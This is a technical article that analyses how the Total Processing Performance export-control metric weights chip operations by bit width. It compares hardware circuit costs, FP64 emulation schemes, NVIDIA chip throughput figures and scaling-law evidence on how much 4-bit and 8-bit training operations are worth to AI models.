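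The rule is already in force, but the Bureau is accepting comments on it until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster identify the threshold and the method of aggregation as key issues for companies to raise. Data centres that were already above the limit have 90 days from the effective date to get a licence if they want to keep providing the service.

Total TPP is still a peak rate, so it does not measure how long the chips are used, how busy they are, or what they are used for. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) accounts for use through a separate exemption. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online retailers and social media companies use, because the Bureau does not consider these systems the same threat to national security. A Chinese retailer could therefore use 1,000 H200s abroad to recommend products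 without triggering the licence requirement, while a Chinese AI developer training a model on the same number would exceed the limit.

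## Does the hardware cost of an operation rise in proportion to its bit width?

TPP gives a 16-bit operation twice the weight of an 8-bit one. This proportional weight fits the advertised speeds of many AI chips and the amount of data they move, but not the size of their multiplier circuits, which grows roughly with the square of the bit width. The hardware resources needed for a whole operation usually grow faster than the width but slower than its square, and they also depend on the number format.

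### The constant product

When halving the bit width doubles a chip's operation rate, the rate times the width stays the same. The table uses NVIDIA's dense matrix rates for the A100 (NVIDIA, 2021) and H100, in trillions of operations per second. INT8 and INT4 are 8-bit and 4-bit integer formats.

| Format | Width | A100 rate | A100 rate × width | H100 rate | H100 rate × width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
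| FP64 | 64 | 19.5 | 1,248 | 67 | 4,288 |
| TF32 | 32 | 156 | 4,992 | 494.5 | 15,824 |
| FP16 | 16 | 312 | 4,992 | 989.5 | 15,832 |
| INT8 | 8 | 624 | 4,992 | 1,979 | 15,832 |
| INT4 | 4 | 1,248 | 4,992 | not listed | not listed |

TF32 is an NVIDIA format that takes up 32 bits in memory, but multiplication uses only 19 of them. If TF32 counts as 32 bits wide, the A100's operation rate multiplied by bit width is exactly constant from 4 bits to 32. On the H100, this product is constant to within rounding, and the FP8 and INT8 rates are equal.

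The main practical argument for weighting operations in proportion to bit width is that it stops a maker from raising or lowering a chip's score by choosing which formats to advertise. The A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second in FP16 and 1,248 trillion in INT4, so without a weight, its maker could quadruple the figure by quoting INT4. With the weight, every format from INT4 to TF32 gives the same score.

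Memory traffic also rises in proportion to bit width. A multiplication reads two operands, so it needs 32 bits of input in FP16 and eight in INT4. The 80-gigabyte A100 can read 2,039 gigabytes per second from memory, which is about 1.02 trillion 16-bit numbers or 4.08 trillion 4-bit numbers. In both formats, the chip can perform about 306 operations for each number it reads. NVFP4 saves slightly less traffic than a plain 4-bit format because it also stores scale factors. NVIDIA says it takes about 1.8 times less memory than FP8 and up to 3.5 times less than FP16, whereas a plain 4-bit format would take two and four times less.

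FP64 does not fit the pattern. On the A100, its bit width times its throughput is only a quarter of the product for the other formats. FP64 numbers are four times as wide as FP16 numbers, but the A100 processes them 16 times more slowly, which matches a weight based on the square of the width. The H100 slows down by a factor of about 15.

### Why multipliers grow with the square of the width

A binary multiplier works like long multiplication on paper. To multiply 13 by 11, which are 1101 and 1011 in binary, it multiplies every digit of the first number by every digit of the second. That takes 4 × 4 = 16 one-bit products, each of which needs a single AND gate, a circuit that outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. The products form four rows, each shifted one place further to the left:

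1101 + 11010 + 00000 + 1101000 = 10001111,

or 13 + 26 + 0 + 104 = 143.

Multiplying two b-bit numbers this way requires b² one-bit products. Adding up the b rows takes b − 1 additions of about b bits each, or roughly b² one-bit adders. Adding two b-bit numbers takes only about b one-bit adders, one for each column. The wires and registers that carry the numbers also grow in proportion to b.

Splitting the numbers in half gives the same result. If each number has 2h bits, with upper half a₁ or c₁ and lower half a₀ or c₀, the product is

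(a₁ × 2ʰ + a₀)(c₁ × 2ʰ + c₀) = a₁c₁ × 2²ʰ + (a₁c₀ + a₀c₁) × 2ʰ + a₀c₀.

Splitting each number into two halves reduces the multiplication to four multiplications of half the width, since multiplying by a power of two only shifts the digits. Each doubling of the width therefore quadruples the number of one-bit products, and going from 8 bits to 64 multiplies it by 64. With Karatsuba multiplication, a method from the 1960s, the number grows more slowly than the square of the width, because the method needs three half-width products instead of four, though it needs more additions.

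### Fraction bits and exponent bits

In a floating-point multiplication, only the fractions go through the multiplier. The circuit adds the exponents:

(1.f × 2ᵉ) × (1.g × 2ᵏ) = (1.f × 1.g) × 2ᵉ⁺ᵏ.

An FP8 number in the E4M3 format stores three fraction bits, but the multiplier also has to process the leading 1, which is not stored. It therefore needs a 4-by-4 multiplier, as *The AetherFloat Family* (2026) notes. The same rule gives the following counts for other formats.

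| Format | Exponent bits to add | Bits to multiply, with the leading 1 | One-bit products |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 11 | 53 | 2,809 |
| FP32 | 8 | 24 | 576 |
| FP16 | 5 | 11 | 121 |
| BF16 | 8 | 8 | 64 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 2 | 2 | 4 |

FP16 and BF16 have the same width and the same weight in TPP, but an FP16 multiplication needs almost twice as many one-bit products. From FP64 to FP4, the number of products falls by a factor of about 700. It would fall by a factor of 256 if it scaled with the square of the total width, and by a factor of 16 if it scaled in proportion to the width.

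The multiplier is only part of the circuit. To add two floating-point numbers, the hardware has to compare their exponents, shift one fraction to line it up with the other, and then put the result back into standard form. *INT v.s. FP* (2025), a comparison of low-bit formats, explains that floating-point adders therefore need more hardware than integer adders, while floating-point multipliers tend to be smaller and more energy-efficient than integer multipliers of the same width. If the running total stays in FP32, the adder that accumulates it does not shrink when the inputs do.

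### Measurements of area and energy

In 2014, the electrical engineer Mark Horowitz published the best-known estimates of the energy used per operation, for chips made with a 45-nanometre process. He estimated that an 8-bit integer multiplication uses about 0.2 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) and a 32-bit one 3.1. Quadrupling the width multiplied the energy by about 15, close to the factor of 16 expected if energy grew with the square of the width. For integer addition, the same increase in width raised the energy from 0.03 to 0.1 picojoules, a factor of a little over three.

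*Fractional Power-of-Two Quantization for Efficient and Effective Multiplier-Free LLM Inference* (2026) also reports steep growth for integer multipliers. Its gate counts come from Yosys, an open-source tool that turns circuit descriptions into logic gates. Doubling the operands from 4 bits to 8 multiplied the number of gates in the integer compute unit by 5.2, more than the fourfold increase that quadratic growth would predict. For an alternative unit without a multiplier, the number grew by a factor of 3.8. These counts exclude the memory and wiring around the unit.

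At 8 bits, the multiplier is already much larger than the adder beside it. In the layout in *Implementation of a 8-bit Wallace Tree Multiplier* (2025), the multiplier covers about 9,305 square micrometres and the accumulator, which adds each product to the running total, about 977. A multiply-accumulate takes about 0.62 picojoules with inputs close to the worst case. (The energy also depends on the data.)

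Besides the array that multiplies fractions, a floating-point multiplier contains circuitry that grows slowly with bit width. *Jack Unit* (2025) reports that the array takes up 73.3% of the multiplier's area in BF16 and 53.8% in FP8. If the array shrinks fourfold between the two formats, as the count of one-bit products suggests, the whole FP8 multiplier would be about 2.9 times smaller than the BF16 one. Halving the width would then save more area than the twofold reduction a proportional rule predicts, but less than the fourfold reduction a quadratic rule predicts.

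Two formats of the same width can also require different amounts of chip area and power. *The AetherFloat Family* compares a standard FP8 multiply-accumulate unit with one for AF8, another 8-bit format. The AF8 unit uses a 3-by-3 multiplier instead of a 4-by-4 one, which gives up one bit of precision. It occupies 681 square micrometres instead of 1,018, or 33% less area, and uses 22% less power. The smaller multiplier may not account for all of this, because the formats also scale their numbers differently.

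The effect on a whole chip is smaller still. *MAC units for a 2x2 int8 systolic array on Tiny Tapeout* (2026) describes a very small chip with four 8-bit multiply-accumulate units. When the designer removed the arithmetic but kept the registers, the chip's area fell from 54,000 to 30,000 square micrometres, so arithmetic took up about 45% of the original area. The rest was registers, control and test circuits.

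As a rough illustration, suppose that the arithmetic on such a chip grew with the square of the width and everything else in proportion to it. Going from 8 bits to 16 would multiply the area by

0.45 × 4 + 0.55 × 2 = 2.9.

Going from 8 bits to 64 would multiply the hardware needed for an operation by about 33, compared with 8 under a proportional rule and 64 under a quadratic one. A large AI chip would have a different split between arithmetic and other hardware. The paper predicts that arithmetic will become the main part of the chip in larger arrays and wider formats, which would bring growth closer to quadratic.

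### Metrics that multiply the two widths

Researchers who compress neural networks often store a model's parameters in fewer bits than the data those parameters multiply, so they need a measure that handles two different widths. The usual form of one such measure, bit operations (BOPs), multiplies the two widths. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers counts as 64 BOPs, and multiplying a 4-bit number by an 8-bit number counts as 32. TPP would give both multiplications the same weight, since it uses the width of the wider input.

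*PokeBNN* (2021) introduced arithmetic computation effort (ACE), which follows the same rule. A multiply-accumulate on an I-bit number and a J-bit number counts as I × J. The rationale is that an arithmetic operation's energy is proportional to the number of one-bit adders it uses, and that specialised AI chips spend most of their energy on arithmetic. Google's TPU chips, for example, spread the overhead of control over 16,000 to 64,000 operations at a time.

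ACE replaced a rule that was closer to linear. Earlier work on binary networks, which use one-bit numbers, counted a one-bit operation as 1/64 of a FLOP, while ACE counts it as 1/1,024 of a 32-bit operation. ACE has no special case for floating-point formats, so FP16 and BF16 operations both count as 256 even though their multipliers differ in size.

*PikeLPN* (2024) reports that ACE correlates very well with two measures from hardware design, the unit-gate model and the full-adder count, differing only by a small constant factor. But ACE covers only multiply-accumulates, so *PikeLPN* extends it to elementwise operations, which process each number in a list separately. These can make up much of the remaining computational work once the multiplications use very few bits.

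A measure called "bit operations" (BOPs) can scale linearly with bit width rather than quadratically. Scala, Mandarino and colleagues describe *FLOPpy*, a Python library from July 2026 that defines BOPs as FLOP times effective bit width, the same linear weighting as TPP. The library intercepts operations while a program runs and checks the precision of each one. Because compressed models often pack several 4-bit numbers into a wider container, it first looks for signs of compression, such as a layer with "Linear4bit" in its name. If it finds none, it uses the data type that the program declares, and if that doesn't reveal the bit width, it assumes 32 bits.

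Scala and colleagues ran the library on DistilGPT-2, a small language model, at four precisions.

| Precision | Billion FLOP | Billion BOPs (linear) | Change in BOPs from 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | 4.108 | 131.4 | – |
| 16-bit floating point | 4.108 | 65.7 | −50.0% |
| 8-bit integer | 4.957 | 58.9 | −55.2% |
| 4-bit | 4.957 | 48.7 | −62.9% |

The FLOP count rises by 21% for the 8-bit and 4-bit models because the program performs extra operations to convert numbers between formats. BOPs fall, but by much less than they would if every operation ran at the labeled width. Dividing BOPs by FLOP gives an average width of about 12 bits for the "8-bit" model and 10 bits for the "4-bit" one. Weighting operations by the labeled width would therefore understate the work, even under a linear rule. Under a quadratic rule, the step from 32-bit to 16-bit would cut the total by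 75% instead of 50%.

Weighting operations by bit width does not account for data movement. Scala and colleagues compared two image-recognition networks at the same precision and found that ResNet-50 needed 11.7% more FLOP than ResNet-34 but took 61% longer and used about 41% more energy. They attribute the longer runtime to operations that depend heavily on memory. Because both networks ran at the same precision, weighting by bit width could not have explained these differences.

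### Building a 64-bit product from 8-bit ones

Another way to compare operations of different widths is to count how many narrow ones it takes to build a wide one. Under TPP, one 64-bit operation counts as eight 8-bit operations, while under a quadratic rule it counts as 64.

The Ozaki scheme computes an FP64 matrix product on low-precision circuits. Ozaki, Uchino and Imamura (2025), in *Ozaki Scheme II*, explain the original version, which splits each matrix into a sum of "slices" that hold a few bits of every number. An FP64 number has 53 significant bits and an INT8 slice holds seven, so eight slices are enough. Multiplying every slice of one matrix by every slice of the other would take 8 × 8 = 64 products, exactly the quadratic figure. But the products of two low-order slices affect only digits beyond the precision of the result, and the scheme skips most of them. With k slices it needs

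k × (k + 1) / 2

matrix products, or 36 for eight slices. The number still grows with the square of the precision.

The second version of the scheme avoids this growth by using remainders. If a whole number is below 35, its remainders after division by 5 and 7 identify it. A computer can therefore multiply 4 by 6 using only their remainders. Dividing 4 and 6 by 5 leaves 4 and 1, whose product is 4. Dividing them by 7 leaves 4 and 6, whose product is 24, which leaves 3 when divided by 7. The only number below 35 that leaves 4 after division by 5 and 3 after division by 7 is 24. This method applies the Chinese Remainder Theorem, and it also works for matrices. The scheme scales the entries to integers, takes their remainders for several divisors of up to 8 bits each, computes one INT8 matrix product per divisor, and combines the results.

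The divisors multiplied together must exceed twice the largest possible entry of the result. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns and 53-bit entries, that bound is

2 × 1,000 × 2⁵³ × 2⁵³ ≈ 2¹¹⁷.

Fifteen suitable divisors just below or equal to 2⁸ are enough, so the scheme needs about 15 INT8 products. This is nearly twice the eight that proportional scaling would give, mainly because the exact product of two numbers has about twice as many bits as either number. The count still grows linearly, by about one product for each extra 4 bits of input precision. Matrix multiplication makes this possible because converting the entries takes only about n² steps, while multiplying the matrices takes n³.

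FP8 circuits need more passes than INT8 circuits because they multiply fewer bits at a time. *Ozaki 2.5* (2026) describes a version with 12 divisors of 9 to 11 bits. The remainders do not fit in the fraction of a single E4M3 number, so the program splits each in two and uses three FP8 products per divisor. One additional pass brings the total to 3 × 12 + 1 = 37 passes.

| Rule or method | 8-bit operations per 64-bit operation |
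|---|---|
| Linear weight | 8 |
| Ozaki scheme II with INT8 | about 15 |
| Ozaki scheme I with INT8, eight slices | 36 |
| Ozaki scheme II with FP8 | 37 |
| Quadratic weight | 64 |

These counts leave out the work of splitting the inputs and assembling the result, which measured speeds include. On NVIDIA's GH200, Ozaki and colleagues reached 56.6 to 80.2 trillion emulated FP64 operations per second with the second scheme. The chip's peak INT8 rate is 1,979 trillion per second, so each emulated FP64 operation took as long as 25 to 35 INT8 operations would at peak speed. The chip's own FP64 circuits reached 61.9 trillion per second in the same study, so emulation was sometimes faster.

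The gap between the count and the advertised speed is larger for Rubin. In *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)*, Matsuoka (2026) divides the chip's FP8 rate of 17,500 trillion operations per second by 37 and gets a ceiling of about 473 trillion FP64 operations per second. NVIDIA advertises 200 trillion, or 87.5 FP8 operations for each FP64 one, which exceeds even the quadratic weight. Matsuoka suggests that the overhead of splitting the inputs explains the difference and proposes to test this by varying the matrix size.

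Emulation is also less effective outside large matrix products. Matsuoka argues that FP8 can be used for most of the matrix work in scientific computing, but in his analysis a three-dimensional Fourier transform, a common step in simulations, takes 4.9 to 6.7 times as long as it would if memory speed were the only limit. The number of 8-bit operations needed to replace one 64-bit operation therefore depends on the task and the algorithm.

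### Chips that break the constant product

The constant product of rate and width results from design choices, which NVIDIA has changed in its recent chips. The next table gives dense rates per chip in trillions of operations per second, with rate times width in parentheses. The rates are calculated from NVIDIA's published specifications for its eight-chip servers.

| Format | B200 | B300 | Rubin |
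|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 37 (2,368) | 1.25 (80) | 33 (2,112) |
| FP16 | 2,250 (36,000) | 2,250 (36,000) | 4,000 (64,000) |
| FP8 | 4,500 (36,000) | 4,500 (36,000) | 17,500 (140,000) |
| INT8 | 4,500 (36,000) | about 190 (1,500) | 250 (2,000) |
| FP4 | 9,000 (36,000) | 13,500 (54,000) | 35,000 (140,000) |

The B200 follows the rule from 4 to 16 bits. On the B300, FP4 is three times as fast as FP8 instead of twice as fast, which raises the product of bit width and rate by half. The table's FP4 figure of 13,500 is slightly below the 14,000 that Lockwood lists, and it would give the B300 a TPP of 54,000 instead of 56,000. NVIDIA's technical article on Blackwell Ultra, the design on which the B300 is based, gives higher rates of 15,000 trillion for FP4 and 5,000 trillion for FP8, but the ratio is again three to one.

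On Rubin, speed departs from proportional scaling between FP16 and FP8, where it rises by a factor of 4.4, slightly more than the fourfold gain a quadratic rule would predict.

Peak rates are weak evidence of how much hardware an operation needs, as the INT8 row shows. INT8 and FP8 numbers have the same width, and the B200 processes them at the same speed. But INT8 is 24 times slower than FP8 on the B300 and 70 times slower on Rubin. This is because NVIDIA devoted less of the newer chips' capacity to INT8, as it did with FP64 on the B300, not because multiplying 8-bit integers became that much harder.

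Consumer chips show the same effect. Ozaki and colleagues list the RTX 4090, a gaming card, at 82.6 trillion operations per second in FP32 and 1.29 trillion in FP64, so doubling the width cuts throughput by a factor of 64. For the card's matrix circuits, the product of throughput and bit width is about 5,285 in FP8 but only 2,643 in FP16 when they deliver the results in FP32.

Weighting operations in proportion to their bit width no longer gives these chips the same score in every format. TPP uses the highest score, so the B300's TPP reflects its FP4 speed, and a program that runs in FP8 gets only two thirds of that score. Likewise, Rubin's TPP is 3.9 times the B200's, but its FP16 rate is only 1.8 times as high.

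### Flat, linear and quadratic weights

A flat rule counts every operation equally, whatever its bit width, as a FLOP count does. A linear rule weights each operation by its width, which suits data movement and the operation rates of chips such as the A100. A quadratic rule weights each operation by the square of its width, which matches how the size of an integer multiplier grows but overstates the growth of circuits in which registers, adders and control logic take up much of the space.

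The choice of scaling rule matters most for the narrowest formats. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices in FP4 counts as about two billion 64-bit operations under the flat rule, 125 million under the linear rule and 7.8 million under the quadratic rule. The table gives the weight of one operation relative to a 64-bit operation.

| Bit width | Flat | Linear | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
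| 16 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/16 |
| 8 | 1 | 1/8 | 1/64 |
| 4 | 1 | 1/16 | 1/256 |

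## Does a wider operation do more for an AI model?

Flat, linear and quadratic weights are all based on the resources an operation uses. An AI developer also cares how much the operation improves the model. Suppose a developer trains the same model twice on the same data, once in FP8 and once in FP4, and the two models turn out equally good. Both runs took the same number of operations, so a 4-bit operation improved the model as much as an 8-bit one, although TPP gives it half the weight. If the FP4 model is worse, the developer can work out how much FP8 training would have produced a model of the same quality. By this measure, TPP's weighting is right only if half as much FP8 training would have been enough.

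Researchers usually measure quality by the loss, a penalty that grows as the model gives a lower probability to the token that comes next. In recent experiments, 4-bit training raised the loss by roughly 0.3% to 1.5%. How much training that gap is equivalent to depends on the size of the run.

### Lower precision as a smaller model

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, proposed that rounding a model's numbers to fewer bits affects the loss in the same way as removing some of its parameters. They started from a standard formula for the loss L of a model with N parameters and D training tokens:

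L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, and the other constants come from fitting the formula to experiments. For a model trained with b-bit numbers, Kumar and colleagues replaced N with an effective number of parameters,

N_eff = N × (1 − e^(−b/γ))³,

where γ measures how sensitive the model is to rounding. The cube is there because they rounded three sets of numbers: the parameters, the intermediate results, and the values that the model stores about earlier tokens. They assumed that cost is proportional to bit width, as TPP does, so a run costs 6 × N × D × b/16. (They note that the real savings from narrower numbers are smaller.)

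The next table uses γ = 4, a round value that nearly reproduces their results. The last column divides the bit width by the effective share of the parameters, which gives the number of bits per effective parameter.

| Bit width | Effective share of parameters | Cost per effective parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15% | 20.4 |
| 4 | 25% | 15.8 |
| 8 | 65% | 12.4 |
| 16 | 95% | 16.9 |

The computation needed is lowest at a width of about 1.9 × γ, or 7.6 bits. This optimum doesn't depend on N or D, so it is the same for small and large budgets. Kumar and colleagues put it at 7 to 8 bits and warned that going below 4 bits would require models more than four times as large. If the developer fixes the model's size in advance, the best width rises slowly with the budget.

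These figures give some support to weighting operations in proportion to their bit width, as TPP does. A 16-bit operation is worth 3.7 times as much as a 4-bit one, close to TPP's factor of four. But an 8-bit operation is worth 68% of a 16-bit one instead of 50%, and extending the formula to 64 bits would make a 64-bit operation worth only 6% more than a 16-bit one.

Kumar and colleagues fitted their formula to 465 training runs with models of 30 to 220 million parameters and up to 26 billion tokens, then checked its predictions on models of up to 1.7 billion parameters. They simulated the rounding, mostly used integer formats, and rounded only in the forward pass, when the model makes its predictions. The 25% figure for 4 bits therefore applies to one fairly simple rounding method, and later researchers found better ones.

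### Better ways to round

*Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) reports that Kumar and colleagues' formula fits floating-point training poorly at low precision, and that adding training data eventually makes a low-precision model worse. *QuEST* (2025) lowered the width with the best trade-off between quality and size to about 4 bits. Its method mixes neighbouring numbers together to spread out unusually large values, then picks the scale that gives the smallest rounding error. Training remained stable even with 1-bit numbers.

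These results concern the forward pass, but about two thirds of the operations in training belong to the backward pass, which computes how to correct the parameters. In *Quartet*, Castro, Panferov and colleagues (2025) ran both passes in MXFP4, a 4-bit format in which each block of 32 numbers shares a power-of-two scale factor. In the forward pass they rounded to the nearest value, because this gives the smallest error. In the backward pass they rounded up or down at random, with the probability set by how close each value was. For example, 1.2 lies between the FP4 values 1 and 1.5, so it becomes 1.5 40% of the time and 1 otherwise, which averages out to 1.2. Random rounding makes individual errors larger, but they don't push the parameters in a consistent direction over a long run.

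Castro and colleagues compared each method with an FP8 baseline on parameter efficiency, the effective share of the parameters, and data efficiency, the effective share of the tokens. On models with 30 million parameters, their 4-bit method scored 0.64 and 0.94. Multiplying the two gives 0.60, so a 4-bit operation was worth 60% of an 8-bit one. At the same width, LUQ-INT4, the strongest earlier 4-bit method in their comparison, scored 0.50 and 0.15, which makes its operations worth less than 8% of 8-bit ones.

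If an FP4 operation does 60% as much for a model as an FP8 operation, FP4 does more in the same time on a chip that runs it twice as fast. But the largest training speed-up over FP8 that Castro and colleagues measured was about 1.8 times, which would make the gain in practice only about 8% (0.60 × 1.8 = 1.08).

### Large training runs in 4 bits

In early 2025, *Optimizing Large Language Model Training Using FP4 Quantization* reported FP4 losses close to those of BF16 for models of up to 13 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* later described a 12-billion-parameter model that NVIDIA trained on 10 trillion tokens. Its loss stayed within 1% of the FP8 version's for most of training, and the gap widened to slightly above 1.5% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the NVFP4 model scored 62.58% and the FP8 model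 scored 62.62%. The NVFP4 model did slightly better in mathematics and worse in coding (56.7% against 59.5%), a difference NVIDIA suspects is partly noise.

*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a much larger NVIDIA model with 550 billion parameters. It is a mixture of experts, so each token uses only some of the parameters, in this case 55 billion. NVIDIA trained it on 20 trillion tokens in NVFP4. For comparison, NVIDIA copied the model at three points and continued each copy in BF16 for 74 billion tokens, rather than training a second full model. The average gap between the two formats was below 0.4%. This comparison could miss any lasting damage from the 4-bit training on trillions of tokens before each copy, although earlier work had found that switching to BF16 recovers most of the lost quality.

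Three other studies from 2026 compared 4-bit training with BF16 from the start. *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs* tested a 4-bit format on Huawei's AI chips. *Full-Stack FP4* extended low precision to attention and to the optimizer, which updates the parameters. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues combined the best parts of several earlier methods.

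| Study | Parameters | Tokens | Baseline | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | 12 billion | 10 trillion | FP8 | slightly above 1.5% |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | 550 billion (55 billion per token) | 20 trillion | BF16 segments | below 0.4% |
| *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs* | 8 and 30 billion | 50 billion | BF16 | below 1% |
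| *Full-Stack FP4* | 3 billion | 64 billion | BF16 | 0.84% |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 8 billion | 1 trillion | BF16 | below 1.2% |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 30 billion (3 billion per token) | 1 trillion | BF16 | below 0.81% |

The runs on 50 and 64 billion tokens are weaker evidence than the long ones. Agrusa and colleagues found that the ranking of 4-bit methods did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and that the methods that ended up worse often looked better at first.

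NVIDIA's long 4-bit runs also kept some parts of the models in higher precision. In the 12-billion-parameter model, these included the first two and last eight blocks of layers, the attention calculations, the layers that convert tokens into numbers, and the output layer. In Nemotron 3 Ultra, they included the last 16 of 108 layers and the attention projections. These exceptions seem necessary. When Agrusa and colleagues put every layer of their 8-billion-parameter model in NVFP4, training broke down after 300 billion tokens. With the last 15% of the network in BF16, training with the same method reached a trillion tokens.

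Two formats of the same width can also differ in usefulness. NVIDIA trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens in both NVFP4 and MXFP4. The loss was about 1.5% higher than in BF16 with NVFP4 and 2.5% higher with MXFP4. MXFP4 needed 36% more tokens to match NVFP4's loss, so each of its operations was worth about 74% of an NVFP4 operation, although TPP would count both as 4-bit.

### How the penalty changes with scale

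*Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining* (Kim, Saha and colleagues, 2026) argues that a larger model or more data cannot fully make up for low precision. Its formula adds two constants to the loss, one for rounding in the forward pass and one for rounding in the backward pass, and neither shrinks as the model or dataset grows. If low precision only reduced the effective number of parameters or tokens, a developer could always compensate by adding more.

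They illustrate the permanent part with a model that has a single parameter. The parameter's best value is 1/4, but the computer must round it to a whole number. The loss is the squared distance from 1/4, so the best whole number is 0, with a loss of 1/16. Training keeps an unrounded copy of the parameter and adjusts it according to the error of the rounded one. When the copy is at 1/2, it rounds up to 1, which is far too high, so one large correction pushes the copy down. The copy then rounds to 0, which is slightly too low, and three small corrections bring it back to 1/2. The rounded parameter therefore spends a quarter of its time at 1, and the average loss is 3/16 however long training lasts.

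Kim and colleagues fitted their formula to some of their 375 runs, which used models of 280 to 910 million parameters, and tested it on held-back runs that were longer or used larger models. Its squared error was up to 4.4 times smaller than that of Castro and colleagues' formula, and up to 11 times smaller in the same kind of test on Castro and colleagues' published runs. In a model with 430 million parameters, using NVFP4 only in the forward pass raised the loss by 0.94%, using it only in the backward pass raised the loss by as little as 0.32%, and using it in both with the best method raised the loss by 1.07%. A 4-bit operation therefore does less harm in the backward pass, where most of the operations are.

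If low precision carries a permanent penalty, the best precision rises with the compute budget. Assuming that NVFP4 runs three times as fast as BF16 and 8-bit arithmetic 1.8 times as fast, Kim and colleagues calculate that developers should switch the forward pass to 8 bits at about 10²⁰ FLOP and use 8 bits for both passes by about 5 × 10²². Nemotron 3 Ultra took about 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the 6PD formula, well above both thresholds. But the second threshold is a long extrapolation, since it is about 300 times the largest run in their experiments.

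The penalty for low precision may also shrink as compute increases. In experiments on models of 10 to 324 million parameters, *Rethinking Shrinkage Bias in LLM FP4 Pretraining* (2026) found that the gap between FP4 and BF16 narrowed with more compute but did not disappear. A theoretical analysis, *Where, When, and How Many Bits?* (2026), concludes that low precision need not put a fixed limit on accuracy, and that the outcome depends on where in the calculation rounding occurs.

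Kim and colleagues' formula also predicts that the gap shrinks, but that it levels off above zero. A shrinking gap therefore does not refute their formula, and models of a few hundred million parameters are probably too small to show whether the gap levels off.

### Useful operations per second: a worked example

The formula of Kim and colleagues makes it possible to convert a loss penalty into operations. For BF16 training, it is

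L = (76,200/N^0.629 + 821,000/D^0.631)^0.767 + 2.546.

1. They trained a model with 429 million parameters on 12.8 billion tokens. The formula gives a BF16 loss of (0.283 + 0.344)^0.767 + 2.546 = 3.245, which matches the measured value.
2. With NVFP4 in both passes, the measured loss was 3.280. According to the formula, BF16 training would have reached 3.280 after 10.7 billion tokens, or 84% of the data. Each 4-bit operation was therefore worth 0.84 BF16 operations.
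3. For MXFP8, an 8-bit format, the formula predicts a loss of 3.250, which makes each operation worth 0.97.
4. The B200's peak rates are 4,500 trillion operations per second in FP8 and 9,000 trillion in FP4. Multiplying by the values above gives 4,365 trillion useful operations per second in FP8 and 7,560 trillion in FP4.

In this run, FP4 would be 73% more productive than FP8 on the B200, although TPP rates the two formats equally on that chip.

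For a larger run, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, the formula predicts a smaller loss gap between NVFP4 and BF16, 0.026 instead of 0.035. But the loss falls so slowly by that stage that even a small gap takes a lot of training to close.

| Run | Format | Value of one operation (BF16 = 1) | Useful rate, B200 | Useful rate, B300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 429 million parameters, 12.8 billion tokens | FP8 | 0.97 | 4,365 | 4,365 |
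| 429 million parameters, 12.8 billion tokens | FP4 | 0.84 | 7,560 | 11,340 |
| 8 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | FP8 | 0.86 | 3,870 | 3,870 |
| 8 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | FP4 | 0.38 | 3,420 | 5,130 |

A 4-bit operation is worth 87% of an 8-bit one in the small run and 44% in the large one. Weighting operations by bit width gives 50%, which is much too low for the small run and slightly too high for the large one. For the large run, FP8 would be the better choice on the B200, but FP4 would be better on the B300, where it is three times as fast as FP8.

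The figures for the large run assume that the permanent penalty is real, that the formula holds far outside the range of the experiments, and that every layer uses the same format. If 15% of the operations stayed in BF16, which runs at a quarter of FP4's speed on the B200, the chip's average rate would fall from 9,000 trillion operations per second to about 6,200 trillion, but the average operation would do more for the model.

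Lower precision also speeds up real training less than peak rates suggest. The B200's peak rate is four times as high in FP4 as in BF16, but NVIDIA's *Using NVFP4 Low Precision Model Training for Higher Throughput Without Losing Accuracy* reports that training in low-precision formats processes only up to about 1.6 times as many tokens per second as training in BF16.

### Running a trained model

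A developer can train a model in 16 bits and then round its parameters to fewer bits to reduce the cost of running it. When a model serves only a few users at a time, its speed depends mainly on how fast the chip can read the parameters from memory. For example, a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 70 gigabytes in an 8-bit format and 35 in a 4-bit one. An A100 that reads 2,039 gigabytes per second could produce at most about 29 tokens per second for a single user at 8 bits and 58 at 4 bits. Even at 58 tokens per second, the model would need only about 8 trillion operations per second, a small fraction of the chip's peak.

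Kumar and colleagues found that the damage from rounding after training grows exponentially as the number of bits falls. It also grows with training tokens per parameter, perhaps because a model that has learned more from its data has less room for error in each parameter. At 8 bits the damage is small for any realistic amount of data. For models trained on far more than 1,000 tokens per parameter, it becomes noticeable at about 5 bits, and below 5 bits it can outweigh the benefit of further training. Later rounding does less damage to models trained in low precision. Castro and colleagues note that careful methods can preserve accuracy at 4 bits or fewer.

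Several developers now prepare their models for 4-bit use. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) lists NVFP4 and BF16 versions of both of NVIDIA's new models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how DeepSeek adapts its model to 4 bits after the main training run. The software rounds the experts' parameters to FP4, then converts them to FP8 for the calculation, so the model learns to work with 4-bit parameters while the chip performs 8-bit operations. The finished model uses the FP4 parameters directly.

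*DeepInfer-Mac* (2026) goes further to fit DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a later model, on a laptop with 24 gigabytes of memory. It stores the experts in 2 to 4 bits on the laptop's drive, taking up 208 gibibytes, or about 3.3 bits per parameter including scale factors. The developers chose the widths by comparing each layer's output with that of the original FP4 version. The first four layers got 3 bits and the last layer got 4, while many middle layers got 2 bits for some of their parameters.

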